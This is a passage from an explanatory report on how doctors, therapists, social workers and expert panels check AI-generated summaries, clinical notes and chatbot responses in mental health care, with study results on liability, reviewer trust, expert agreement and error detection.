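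The association's best argument concerns errors that a doctor cannot check. According to Bettelheim, it points out that a tool might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor might be unable to verify what information it used. Holding the doctor liable would not help catch such an error, but holding the developer liable might lead it to display the tool's inputs. The argument is weaker for errors that a doctor could find in a minute, because protecting doctors from liability for those too would remove one of their reasons to look.

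### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with an AI

The law may also discourage doctors from rejecting an AI's advice. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026), Bettelheim reported that mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly when an AI had disagreed with them. The experiment dates from June 2025 and involved AI that reads scans rather than a language model.

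More than 1,300 members of the public read about two patients who sued radiologists for missing an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for a missed brain bleed:

| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI mentioned) | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
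| It also missed the bleed, and they learned how often its negative results were wrong | 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |

In a second scenario, about a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had detected the cancer.

In both scenarios, the AI was right when it disagreed with the radiologist, so the results do not show that jurors punish doctors who correctly overrule an AI. A patient who received the right diagnosis would have little reason to sue. But a radiologist has to decide before knowing who is right. Overruling a warning adds legal risk if the warning proves correct, and ordering another scan avoids that risk. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, fears that doctors will order more unnecessary tests.

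Half of the jurors sided with the patient even when the radiologist had agreed with the mistaken AI, so agreement alone gave radiologists little protection. Jurors were more forgiving when they knew the AI's error rate, which gives doctors a reason to want hospitals to measure and publish it.

How the radiologist used the AI also affected whether people sided with the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 53% did. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also describes this work. Trials have found mixed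 evidence that doctors are more accurate when they decide before seeing the AI's result, but doing so may make a wrong decision easier to defend.

A larger experiment separates the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of the treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 1,202 American and 1,358 German members of the public and 248 German doctors. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who suffered harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

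The researchers found that people judged doctors more harshly for rejecting the AI when it recommended the standard dose, but not when it recommended a non-standard dose. A doctor who rejects the standard dose also gives an unusual treatment, however, so this comparison mixes two reasons for criticism. Arranging the American ratings by the dose that the patient received makes the pattern clearer:

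| Dose the patient received | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

American participants rated the decision 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose was chosen. They rated the standard dose 0.29 points higher than the non-standard one, with or without the AI's support. They therefore gave the AI's recommendation at least as much weight as standard medical practice in this case. German doctors' opinions matter because German courts rely on medical experts. Among the German doctors, the AI's support clearly raised ratings only for the non-standard dose, by about 0.75 points.

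Participants in all these experiments judged short written cases, without hearing witnesses or discussing a verdict. Real trials may turn out differently, and American courts have few precedents on medical AI. But a doctor who expects jurors to reason this way has a legal motive to accept AI advice, besides saving the time it takes to check it.

Yesil recommends that hospitals compare original AI drafts with the signed records to find out what reviewers miss. But a patient's lawyer might use the same drafts to show that a doctor had deleted a correct warning. Unless the law protects such audits, hospitals may be reluctant to keep the drafts.

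## How therapists and social workers check AI summaries

Therapists often give clients tasks to do between sessions, such as keeping a journal or recording their moods. *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) describes TheraTrack, a tool that summarises this homework and links the summary's statements to the client's original entries. Its summaries are the closest real counterpart to the journal summary in the invented example.

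### Fourteen therapists and a fictional client

The researchers first asked 27 licensed therapists how they keep track of homework. All relied on what clients told them in sessions, 14 also used paper worksheets, and only five used an app or other technology. Without an AI summary, some therapists may therefore look hurriedly through scattered papers rather than read every entry carefully.

TheraTrack ran on GPT-4o. Besides the summary, it had charts of the client's mood, sleep and completed tasks, and a chatbot that answered questions about the client. The researchers instructed the model to use only the client's data and to write "No data" where information was missing.

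Between March and May 2025, 14 therapists each spent 15 to 20 minutes exploring the records of a fictional client, a first-year doctoral student who feared his adviser's judgement. They thought aloud as they worked, then answered interview questions and filled in a questionnaire. Eleven strongly agreed that the AI summaries helped reduce their workload. Eight reported strong trust in the summaries, and the other six moderate trust.

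The researchers measured workload and trust with one question each. They did not time the therapists, and nobody reviewed the same homework without AI, so the reduction in workload is only the therapists' impression. The researchers did not add errors to the summaries or score them for accuracy. The eight therapists may have been right to trust the summaries, but the study cannot show whether any of the 14 would have noticed a mistake.

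### How the therapists came to trust the tool

Some therapists were sceptical at first but came to trust the summaries after comparing them with the charts or the client's own entries, sometimes through the chatbot. One worried about the connections the AI drew and liked being able to ask what information it had used. Asking verifies the summary only if the therapist then reads the entries the chatbot retrieves, and the chatbot may leave out entries that contradict the summary.

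Other therapists trusted the summary from the start, and the links strengthened their trust. Some found it hard to imagine that TheraTrack could hallucinate, because its statements linked to the client's data. But a link shows only the supposed source of a statement. In the CORA trial, physicians often abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

The therapists also considered the tool low-risk because it only summarised homework and left the decisions to them. In the invented example, the therapist also makes every decision, but the summary could still mislead her by leaving out that her client had stopped taking an antidepressant.

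Wang and colleagues suggest that the therapists trusted their own oversight more than they trusted the model. That trust is justified only if they keep checking. The researchers point out that links help people find errors only when they choose to check and have time. Therapists who open several links while a researcher watches may not open any when they have only ten minutes between clients.

### The work of reconciling two readings

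Checking a summary's interpretation took extra work. When a summary emphasised a theme that a therapist had not seen as important, she had to stop and think about why. One therapist compared the client's words with the patterns in the summary, but did not assume that a difference made the summary wrong. The effort may be worthwhile because it can reveal something the therapist has overlooked. Total workload could still fall if collecting the papers used to take longer than this checking.

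Comparing the summary with the charts works best if the therapist has already formed her own view. One therapist studied the charts first and, if the client had slept badly, knew to look in the summary for possible reasons. This helps a therapist find the relevant passage quickly, but it may also lead her to accept the first plausible cause the AI offers.

None of the therapists had met the fictional client, so they could not compare the summary with what he had said in earlier sessions, as therapists can with their own clients. But the researchers had also given him a full set of records, and they acknowledge that real entries may be sparse, ambiguous or contradictory. When a client has written only three lines in two weeks, a model's summary is more likely to include guesses.

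### Novices and experienced therapists

The researchers counted the nine therapists with more than three years of practice as experienced. This group mainly valued TheraTrack for its speed. The novices used it to double-check their own interpretations and felt more confident when its output matched them. One experienced therapist, with four years of practice, also wanted to make sure she had not missed anything.

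A novice with no colleague to ask may benefit from a second reading from an AI, although both readings may be wrong in the same way. One first-year therapist welcomed the extra confidence but worried about other new clinicians. She had recently met a master's student who believed whatever the textbook said and left little room for the client's experience.

Another first-year therapist said that she needed the full summary at first "to really trust what the system was telling me". She expected to prefer a version with only the highlights later, and to return to the full one for complex cases, but she had used the tool in only one session. A shorter summary would save time but leave out more of the client's material. Checking that the full summary is accurate would not show her whether the shorter one keeps the facts that matter.

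### How social workers check AI notes

Therapists using TheraTrack could at least go back to written entries. Social workers, by contrast, increasingly use tools that record a conversation and draft the official note from it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the British Christian charity CARE, reports that 85 local authorities use such tools in social care.

The *Transcribing trust* project examined how social workers use AI transcription tools. It was run by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British organisation that studies how data and AI affect society. The project's report, *Scribe and prejudice?* (February 2026), covers 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The team conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest with managers and technical experts. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the findings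 on the day of publication in a webinar, whose transcript is CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*.

Most of the social workers saved time. Some cut the time they spent producing documents by half, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several described large improvements in their lives, such as working normal hours for the first time in years. They also felt more attentive in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

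The time they spent checking varied just as widely. Some skimmed the draft for about two minutes, looking for glaring errors, then pasted it into the council's system. Others checked it line by line and saved no time. CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation that gives legal advice on social care, mentions checks lasting an hour.

Part of this range must reflect differences between the documents, since a summary of a routine phone call needs less checking than an assessment for a court. But the people who save the most time may also be those who check least, so a council that judges the tool by hours saved could mistake skipped checks for efficiency. In Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one social worker said her team discussed time saved more often than quality. One manager hoped staff could make two home visits a day instead of one,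 which would use up time they might have spent checking.

Bruff reported that nobody described AI errors remaining in their own records, because they were confident they caught them, but some had seen such errors in their colleagues' work. One had found wrong names and a remark about somebody's cat in a child's file. The first-year therapist who tried TheraTrack likewise valued the tool for herself but worried about other new clinicians using it. We would expect this pattern if people remember the errors they catch and never learn about the ones they miss, so their confidence is poor evidence that their checking works.

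Interviews with 39 people cannot show how often errors reach official records. Bruff said councils' evaluations could not show this either, because they tend to measure efficiency and rarely measure the quality of the records.

### A false record of suicidal thoughts

In the most serious case, which Bruff described, an AI note indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker noticed the error and said it could have had consequences later on "if I hadn't checked that". CARE writes that such false warnings have appeared in official records, but the social worker removed this one before the note reached the council's system.

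Nobody has measured how often this happens, but even a low rate could matter. One Scottish council has about 300 regular users of its tool. If each produces five notes a week and one note in 1,000 contains a false statement about suicide, the council would get 78 such notes a year. If social workers caught 90% of them, about eight would still enter people's files.

The social worker could recognise the error because they had been in the conversation. A colleague who opens the file a year later has no memory of the conversation to check it against, and has good reason to take a suicide warning seriously. The colleague may copy the warning into a referral, and an AI tool may repeat it when summarising the file. A court or hospital could then find it in three documents and take a single error for three separate observations.

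Deleting a warning can be just as dangerous, because the client may have said something that the social worker did not hear or has forgotten. If no recording is available, the safest check is usually to ask the client. Therapists and social workers have this advantage over a lawyer with a doubtful citation, although the client may be unwilling to repeat what they said.

Parker (2026), a member of the institute's staff, argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that subtle bias is harder to spot than false content. Social Work Today mentions a study in which AI summaries downplayed women's needs. A social worker who checks a single note may find every sentence accurate and still be unable to tell that the tool would have described a man's needs in more urgent terms. Finding that kind of bias requires comparing many summaries, so councils or developers have to look for it.

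### AI notes in psychiatry

Wording errors matter especially in mental health because clinicians rely on language for diagnosis. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a review from August 2026, notes that symptoms may appear in how people speak, such as disorganised speech in psychosis or increased talkativeness in mania. A model that turns a confused account into clear prose could remove the evidence of confusion, even if it reports every fact correctly.

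In March 2025, eight psychiatrists in Dubai held consultations with actors, first typing their own notes and later using an AI scribe, which was new to all of them. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues interviewed them afterwards for *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026). The psychiatrists liked being able to look at the patient instead of the screen, and one estimated that the AI did 90% of the documentation work.

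The scribe also made mistakes, such as describing a patient's affect (the emotion a person visibly expresses) as "euphoric" in one note when it was not. The scribe worked from sound alone, so it had no access to the patient's face. Some psychiatrists adapted by telling patients what they observed, such as fidgeting. This gives the scribe better evidence but also changes the conversation.

In another note, the psychiatrist had asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased with this translation, but Bokhari and colleagues warn that such phrases can imply a more thorough assessment than took place. If a psychiatrist had asked only about the previous night, for instance, the same phrase would overstate what the patient had denied. A reviewer might not stop to question it because it is so common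 in psychiatric notes.

The evidence needed to check a psychiatric note depends on the statement:

| Statement in the note | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| The patient denied hearing voices | A recording or transcript |
| The patient's affect was euphoric | The psychiatrist's own observation, or a video |
| The patient has no thoughts of suicide | A recording for what the patient said, and further questions for whether it is still true |
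| The patient avoids friends out of fear of rejection | No single piece of evidence |

The scribe did help with one kind of omission by marking topics in its assessment template that the psychiatrist had not raised, such as the patient's forensic history (contact with the police and courts). Similar prompts could be useful for risk assessment, but they rely on a fixed list, so they would not reveal that the scribe had left out something unexpected that a patient mentioned.

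One psychiatrist thought it was good that the AI scribe made mistakes, because people would rely too much on a perfect one. A scribe that rarely makes mistakes may be more of a problem, since people find rare errors harder to notice. Another psychiatrist would type notes when rested and use the scribe when work piled up, and so would have AI drafts to check on the days with the least time to check them.

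### Errors that experts found by comparing texts

Two studies give a better idea of what a careful reviewer can find when the source is available. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl et al., 2026) examined 63 psychiatric notes that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten in language patients could understand. Three psychiatrists compared the versions, although they agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a very old model, and newer ones would probably do better.

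One original note read "No suicidality", and the model wrote that the patient did not express any suicidal thoughts. The new sentence is true and sounds equivalent, but psychiatrists use "suicidality" to cover intentions and behaviour as well as thoughts. A later reader would no longer know that the psychiatrist had ruled out all three. In other notes, the model attributed behaviour to the wrong family member.

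Another note recorded that a patient "sleeps [feels like it, doesn't look at the clock]". The model wrote that the patient felt she did not sleep, but the three psychiatrists understood the note to mean that she felt she slept adequately and did not know for how long. The note is so brief that the surest way to find out what it meant would be to ask the psychiatrist who wrote it.

The second study, *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, published in July 2026, had better results. Experts compared summaries by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with transcripts of interviews about early signs of psychosis. The paper reports that 93.3% of the summaries fully represented the relevant part of the transcript, and that none omitted a safety concern. In 2.7%, the model had invented something that affected the patient's score.

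The model's invented claims were usually that a symptom distressed the patient or disrupted daily life. The scoring instructions mentioned distress and disruption, and the model sometimes added them when the patient had not reported them. Such claims are hard to spot without the transcript because many people with these symptoms are distressed. The experts had the transcript and a narrow set of questions, whereas a therapist reviewing a note after a long day may have neither.

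Evidence from everyday use is less precise. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, most of the physicians and psychologists felt a scribe reduced their documentation burden. They also reported omissions, occasional inaccuracies and too little about patients' psychological and social circumstances. The researchers did not measure accuracy. Koeszegi (2026), in *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers*, describes a prototype in Austrian nursing homes that drafted notes from 40 recordings of real conversations. Every summary contained useful information, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant content.

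### When memory is the only check

Therapists have traditionally not recorded most of their sessions, but an AI scribe needs at least a temporary recording to write the note. One psychiatrist in Bokhari and colleagues' study feared that a glitch could erase a recording when no backup notes existed. The researchers point out that keeping recordings as a backup would protect against such losses but increase the risk to patients' privacy. If the service deletes a recording before the therapist has reviewed the note, the therapist can check it only against their own memory and the client's.

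Even with a transcript, a full check of an AI summary would take a long time. At 150 words a minute, a 50-minute session produces 7,500 words, which take half an hour to read. A therapist with six clients a day would need three hours, probably longer than she would have spent writing the notes herself. But she could search the transcript for a single statement, such as one about suicide, in a minute or two. A transcript is therefore most useful for settling doubts about statements she already considers important.

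Memory is also an unreliable standard. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible* (Joung, Nam et al., 2026), four South Korean social workers used an AI scribe for two weeks, and it brought up information they had missed in client interviews. Some of the British social workers also felt that their tools recorded things they might have forgotten. When a therapist doesn't remember a statement in the note, the model may have invented it or she may have forgotten it. Without a recording, she has to ask the client.

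Using AI to write notes may weaken the memory a therapist needs to check them. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) argues that psychologists who lightly edit AI-written notes instead of writing their own may reflect less and remember their cases less well. Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, quoted by CARE, similarly sees writing as a way to make sense of what one has heard.

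The idea is plausible, but van Zyl's evidence comes largely from other fields, such as essay writing and colonoscopy. A scribe might also help therapists remember sessions by letting them listen instead of typing. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning therapists to write their own notes or edit a scribe's draft, then asking them a week later what the client had said.

### What guidance asks of reviewers

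Social workers accept responsibility for AI notes but have little help in deciding how to check them. In a report quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that social workers' views of what human review should involve vary significantly. Some councils ban AI transcription in statutory work (tasks the law requires of them), while others encourage it. Some police forces ban it in joint meetings with social workers and children. The institute wants regulators and councils to write common guidance.

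In the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in the Scottish council of Dumfries and Galloway, described a stricter rule. Staff there must edit every AI note before copying it into the official system, and they remain responsible for the note's content. Managers also check that records are personal to the child or family and do not look as though AI wrote them.

The rule makes it harder to paste a draft unread, but a social worker could satisfy it by changing the opening sentence without verifying the rest, as some clinicians in the paediatric emergency department edited drafts without verifying them. A manager reviewing the draft may notice an impersonal style, but a manager who was not at the meeting can't spot a false statement that sounds natural. A more useful rule might name the statements that staff must always confirm, such as those about suicide, abuse, medication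 and who did what to whom.

Guidance for therapists often starts with consent. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 advice from the state of Utah that therapists should obtain informed consent before using AI and explain what data they collect and why. Only two of the eight psychiatrists in Bokhari's study indicated that they had asked for permission to record, although their patients were actors. *AI Use is Rising Among Social Workers and Their Clients* (Social Work Advocates, 2026), from the American social workers' association, also reminds readers of their duty to follow emerging ethical standards. Consent affects checking because clients who refuse to let a service keep a recording also remove the best evidence for correcting the note.

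The public seems to care a lot about human review. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, asked carers in England to judge one of three versions of a care assessment. The social worker took notes by hand, used AI and checked the summary, or used AI with no mention of a check. Leaving out any mention of the check lowered ratings on almost every measure, including fairness and transparency. With the check, the AI version was rated better than handwritten notes on some measures, such as transparency, and worse on others, such as privacy. The carers read only that a social worker had checked the summary, not how thoroughly.

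## Whether mental health experts agree on what is correct

Requiring a therapist to approve every AI summary assumes that another competent therapist would usually reach the same verdict. If qualified experts often disagree about an output, one expert's approval is weak evidence that it is correct.

Suppose two therapists review the same 100 summaries. Each accepts 80, but they both accept only 67. When the first therapist accepts a summary, the second accepts it 84% of the time (67 of 80), barely more often than the 80% she accepts overall. They disagree about 26 summaries. If every summary is either right or wrong, one therapist is mistaken in each disagreement, so they misjudge an average of at least 13 summaries each. The average would be higher if they were also both wrong about some summaries they agree on.

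### Measuring agreement and detection

The two therapists agree on 74 summaries, because they both accept 67 and both reject seven. But they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater reliability, corrects for this:

κ = (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.19

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two raters.

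Researchers often measure agreement between ratings on a scale with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. If one psychiatrist gives three responses 3, 4 and 5 points and another gives them 1, 2 and 3, they rank the responses identically, but the ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.33 because the second psychiatrist is two points stricter. A common guideline treats values below 0.40 as poor.

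The F1 score measures how well a person or program detects errors. It combines precision (the share of flagged outputs that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong outputs that are flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If ten of 100 responses contain hallucinations and a reader flags 12 responses, six of them correctly, precision is 50%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.55. F1 depends on how common hallucinations are. A reader who flagged all 100 responses would score 0.18, or 0.67 if half of the responses contained hallucinations.

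### Three psychiatrists rating chatbot responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, all older than today's leading models. After training together on the rubric for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists independently rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

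| Quality | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every quality they rated, including correctness. Averaging more ratings would help. But for severity of harm, it would take about 14 such psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.75, the guideline's threshold for excellent, and no clinic could assign that many to review its AI tool's output.

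For each topic, the researchers measured how far the three ratings were from their average. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give a value of 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The values were 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the topic with the least disagreement. Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists most, but responses about psychotic hallucinations had a slightly higher value (0.602).

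The average gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was therefore real but modest. Individual cases were more worrying, as seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm, and the ratings of the most disputed one differed about as much as if the psychiatrists had given it 2, 4 and 5 on every quality. The researchers did not report the ICC by topic, so it is unclear whether the psychiatrists were worse at telling good responses from bad ones when the user was suicidal.

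In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. The first considered whether a response could hurt someone. The second considered whether it would lead the user to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. The third stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks, and that averaging their ratings produces a compromise that none of them would endorse.

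### Different frameworks or a faulty rubric

The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, and explained that a high mark required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. As the researchers argue, these are different views of what a chatbot should do.

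The rubric made the disagreement worse. A 2 was only for responses that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 was only for those that stated the chatbot's role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A response that recommended professional care without stating its role fitted neither description. Asking about the disclaimer and the recommendation separately would probably have produced much better agreement, though the psychiatrists could still have disagreed about which mattered more.

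The harm ratings also fit the proposed frameworks poorly. In the published rubric, a severity score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, so the third psychiatrist, whose average of 4.73 was the highest, saw the least harm. Jafari and colleagues interpret this high score as meaning more harm and cite it as evidence of a coherent, demanding framework. The second psychiatrist, who cared most about engagement, saw more harm than the one who put safety first.

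Only one psychiatrist used each framework, so nobody can separate a framework's effect from that psychiatrist's personal strictness. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individuals rating inconsistently. A better test would ask many psychiatrists to state their framework before rating, then check whether those who share a framework agree more with each other than with the others.

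Experts on other panels have also disagreed with each other. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians used an early version of a different rubric to rate how chatbots handled suicide risk. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 48% of the time on whether the chatbot detected the risk and 36% of the time on whether it responded appropriately. But in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians comparing two models' responses agreed more about which was safer than about which they preferred overall.

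Clinicians also disagreed about psychiatric diagnoses before chatbots existed. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, in which agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. A better rubric would probably reduce disagreement about AI responses, but it is unlikely to eliminate it.

### Checking a chatbot against a panel's verdict

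Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, used a panel's verdict as the correct answer. Three annotators from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and caregivers, had to agree on whether a mental health chatbot's response contained an error, and a senior expert settled disputes. A hallucination might be an invented drug, such as "Anxiolyze-500", and an omission might be a reply to someone with thoughts of self-harm that gives no crisis line. The panel found hallucinations in 87 of 4,418 responses and omissions in 124 of 3,368.

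The researchers then compared several ways of detecting these errors. In their own method, a language model scored each response on clinically relevant features, such as invented names, contradictions and professional tone. A conventional classifier learned from the panel's labels how to weigh these scores. The following F1 scores come from sets in which about half of the responses had errors:

| Method | Hallucinations | Omissions |
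|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini judging responses directly | 0.169 | 0.60 |
| Simple text statistics, such as length and punctuation | 0.661 | 0.532 |
| Clinically designed features | 0.717 | 0.637 |
| Flagging every response (calculated) | 0.667 | 0.667 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was right every time it flagged a hallucination, but it caught only 9.3% of them, so the absence of a flag was almost no evidence that a response was free of hallucinations. The feature method classified about 75% of the responses correctly in the hallucination test and 65% in the omission test, which makes it much more useful than its narrow lead over flagging every response suggests.

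The method would do less well where errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 responses contained hallucinations, as in the full collection, it would catch about 13, miss about seven, and flag about 200 sound responses. A person would have to examine more than 200 responses to find the 13 errors.

Individual annotators reached an average F1 of 0.536. This does not show that the method performs better than people, because annotators judged different samples and errors were so rare that some annotators saw none. The researchers also excluded the 178 of 233 annotators who scored below 0.2. Among those who remained, licensed mental health providers scored 0.426 and members of the public scored 0.667.

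Hussain and colleagues suggest that patients and caregivers did better than clinicians because they have experienced mental health problems directly. The clinicians' lower scores may also partly reflect different standards. A mixed panel chose the labels, so a clinician who applied a stricter professional standard would lose points whenever the panel disagreed.

A model trained on such labels learns to predict the panel's judgments. This works well enough for an invented drug, which any panel should reject and anyone can look up. When the model detects no omission, that only means the response resembles those the panel considered complete. The method also missed an obvious error, putting the probability of a hallucination at 0.05% when a chatbot referred to "a mental health professional (like me)".

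Newer and larger models may be better judges, but they can be lenient. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, an AI judge gave chatbots the top rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians. It never gave the worst rating, which clinicians gave 7% of the time. A hospital that used such a judge to decide which outputs need human review would let through many responses that clinicians would question.

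AI judges can still be useful for comparing models. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI judges with three human experts. The judges and experts ranked models similarly on guidance and informativeness (ICC 0.85 to 0.95) but agreed much less on safety (0.26 to 0.69). The experts gave every model an average safety score between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, which left little difference by which to rank them. These results are based on averages over 1,000 conversations, so even a high ICC does not show that a judge can check a single response.

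### Better agreement on therapy sessions

Experts agree more when they answer specific questions about what happened. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) studied fidelity, or how closely a therapist follows a treatment manual. Two supervisors read transcripts of ten therapy sessions for people with serious mental illness and answered 60 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the therapist had set an agenda. The kappa for agreement between the two supervisors was 0.71.

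Some of that agreement may come from differences between the questions. If therapists nearly always do some of the things on the list and rarely do others, two supervisors will agree on many answers even if neither notices how one session differs from another. Still, 0.71 is a good result, because many of the questions required judgement, such as how well the therapist understood the client.

The researchers' chosen version of Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run locally, reached a kappa of 0.46 with the supervisors. They also tested its scores against the planned treatment instead of expert opinion. In a separate trial, it gave sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy higher average scores than sessions of supportive contact on all five skills, though one of the differences could be due to chance. In the original study, its average score for social skills training rose from 1.30 to 3.22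 in the two weeks when the manual called for that training. These tests show that the model detects real differences between groups of sessions, but not that it scores each session correctly.

Pillai and colleagues also asked three mental health experts which of two pieces of AI-written feedback for therapists was better. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.15 for which was more actionable and −0.02 for which was clearer. The experts rated both kinds of feedback highly in a separate test, so the two may have differed too little for the experts to agree on which was better. Asking which text is better also leaves each expert to choose a standard.

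### Therapists who like AI answers but do not recommend them

Experts may approve of an answer without checking whether it is true. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, showed 23 licensed therapists answers to questions from a public forum. For each question, one answer came from a therapist on the forum and the other from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The 23 therapists generally rated the AI answers higher, including on clarity, respect and professional acceptability.

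Yet only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a language model to patients for general information. For the kind of advice given in therapy, 4% were at least somewhat likely to recommend one, and 70% were extremely unlikely to. They often mentioned the risk of incorrect or harmful content.

These views are compatible. The researchers had checked in advance that none of the answers was harmful, so the ratings could not measure how often a model gives dangerous advice. A therapist who recommends a model must consider its worst answers as well as its typical ones. Wang and colleagues also point out that forum answers may fall short of the standard of real therapy, and the AI answers were longer.

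*Mind Companion* (2026) found the same preference with a newer model. In that study, 11 mental health professionals rated responses from GPT-5.2 above those of the original therapist without knowing which was which. The comparison used only ten pairs of responses and measured the experts' opinions, not whether clients improved.

### What models recommend to clinicians

Disagreement among experts also makes it hard to test treatment advice. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) therefore audited 41 models without an answer key. They gave each model 19 invented cases, worded as if they came from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient, and recorded which treatments it recommended.

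The models often agreed with each other, recommending dialectical behaviour therapy for borderline personality disorder in 98.5% of relevant answers. This agreement is reassuring, but different models can make the same mistake.

The models' answers depended heavily on who asked. For binge-eating disorder, models answering an open question recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the United States, in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. Some of the gap may be because the clinicians' cases always named the disorder, while the patients' cases often described only symptoms. Clinicians also received more details that they could check. Models gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions of two antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) in answers to clinicians, but in only four of 82 in answers to patients and caregivers.

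In a separate task, 29 of the models rated treatments as a first choice on a scale from −3 to +3. They gave deep brain stimulation for OCD an average of −1.8, although models recommended it in 95% of answers to a question about procedures. In 382 of the 408 answers that mentioned it, the models reserved it for patients whose illness had not responded to other treatments. A clinician who remembers the treatment but not this restriction could mistake it for a first choice.

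Human coders sometimes disagreed even about what the models had written. Pairs of coders agreed well on whether an answer advised against a treatment (alpha 0.84). They agreed on whether an answer advised consulting a professional in 77% of cases, but alpha was only 0.39 because most answers contained such advice, which made chance agreement high.

### What verification can mean

Disagreement between two experts means different things for different claims:

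| Claim | What can settle a disagreement |
|---|---|
| The client turned down two dinners | The journal |
| The usual starting dose is 50 mg | A current drug reference |
| The client scored 14 on a depression questionnaire | The client's answers, added up again |
| The therapist set an agenda | The transcript and a written definition of an agenda |
| The client is withdrawing to protect herself from conflict | Possibly nothing |

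If experts disagree about any of the first three claims, at least one of them is wrong, and one careful person with the right source can settle the question. A second opinion mainly protects against carelessness. If they disagree about the fourth, they may have applied different definitions to the same passage, and a written definition then helps more than a third expert. Even a correct questionnaire score does not establish whether the client is depressed, because that requires a diagnosis.

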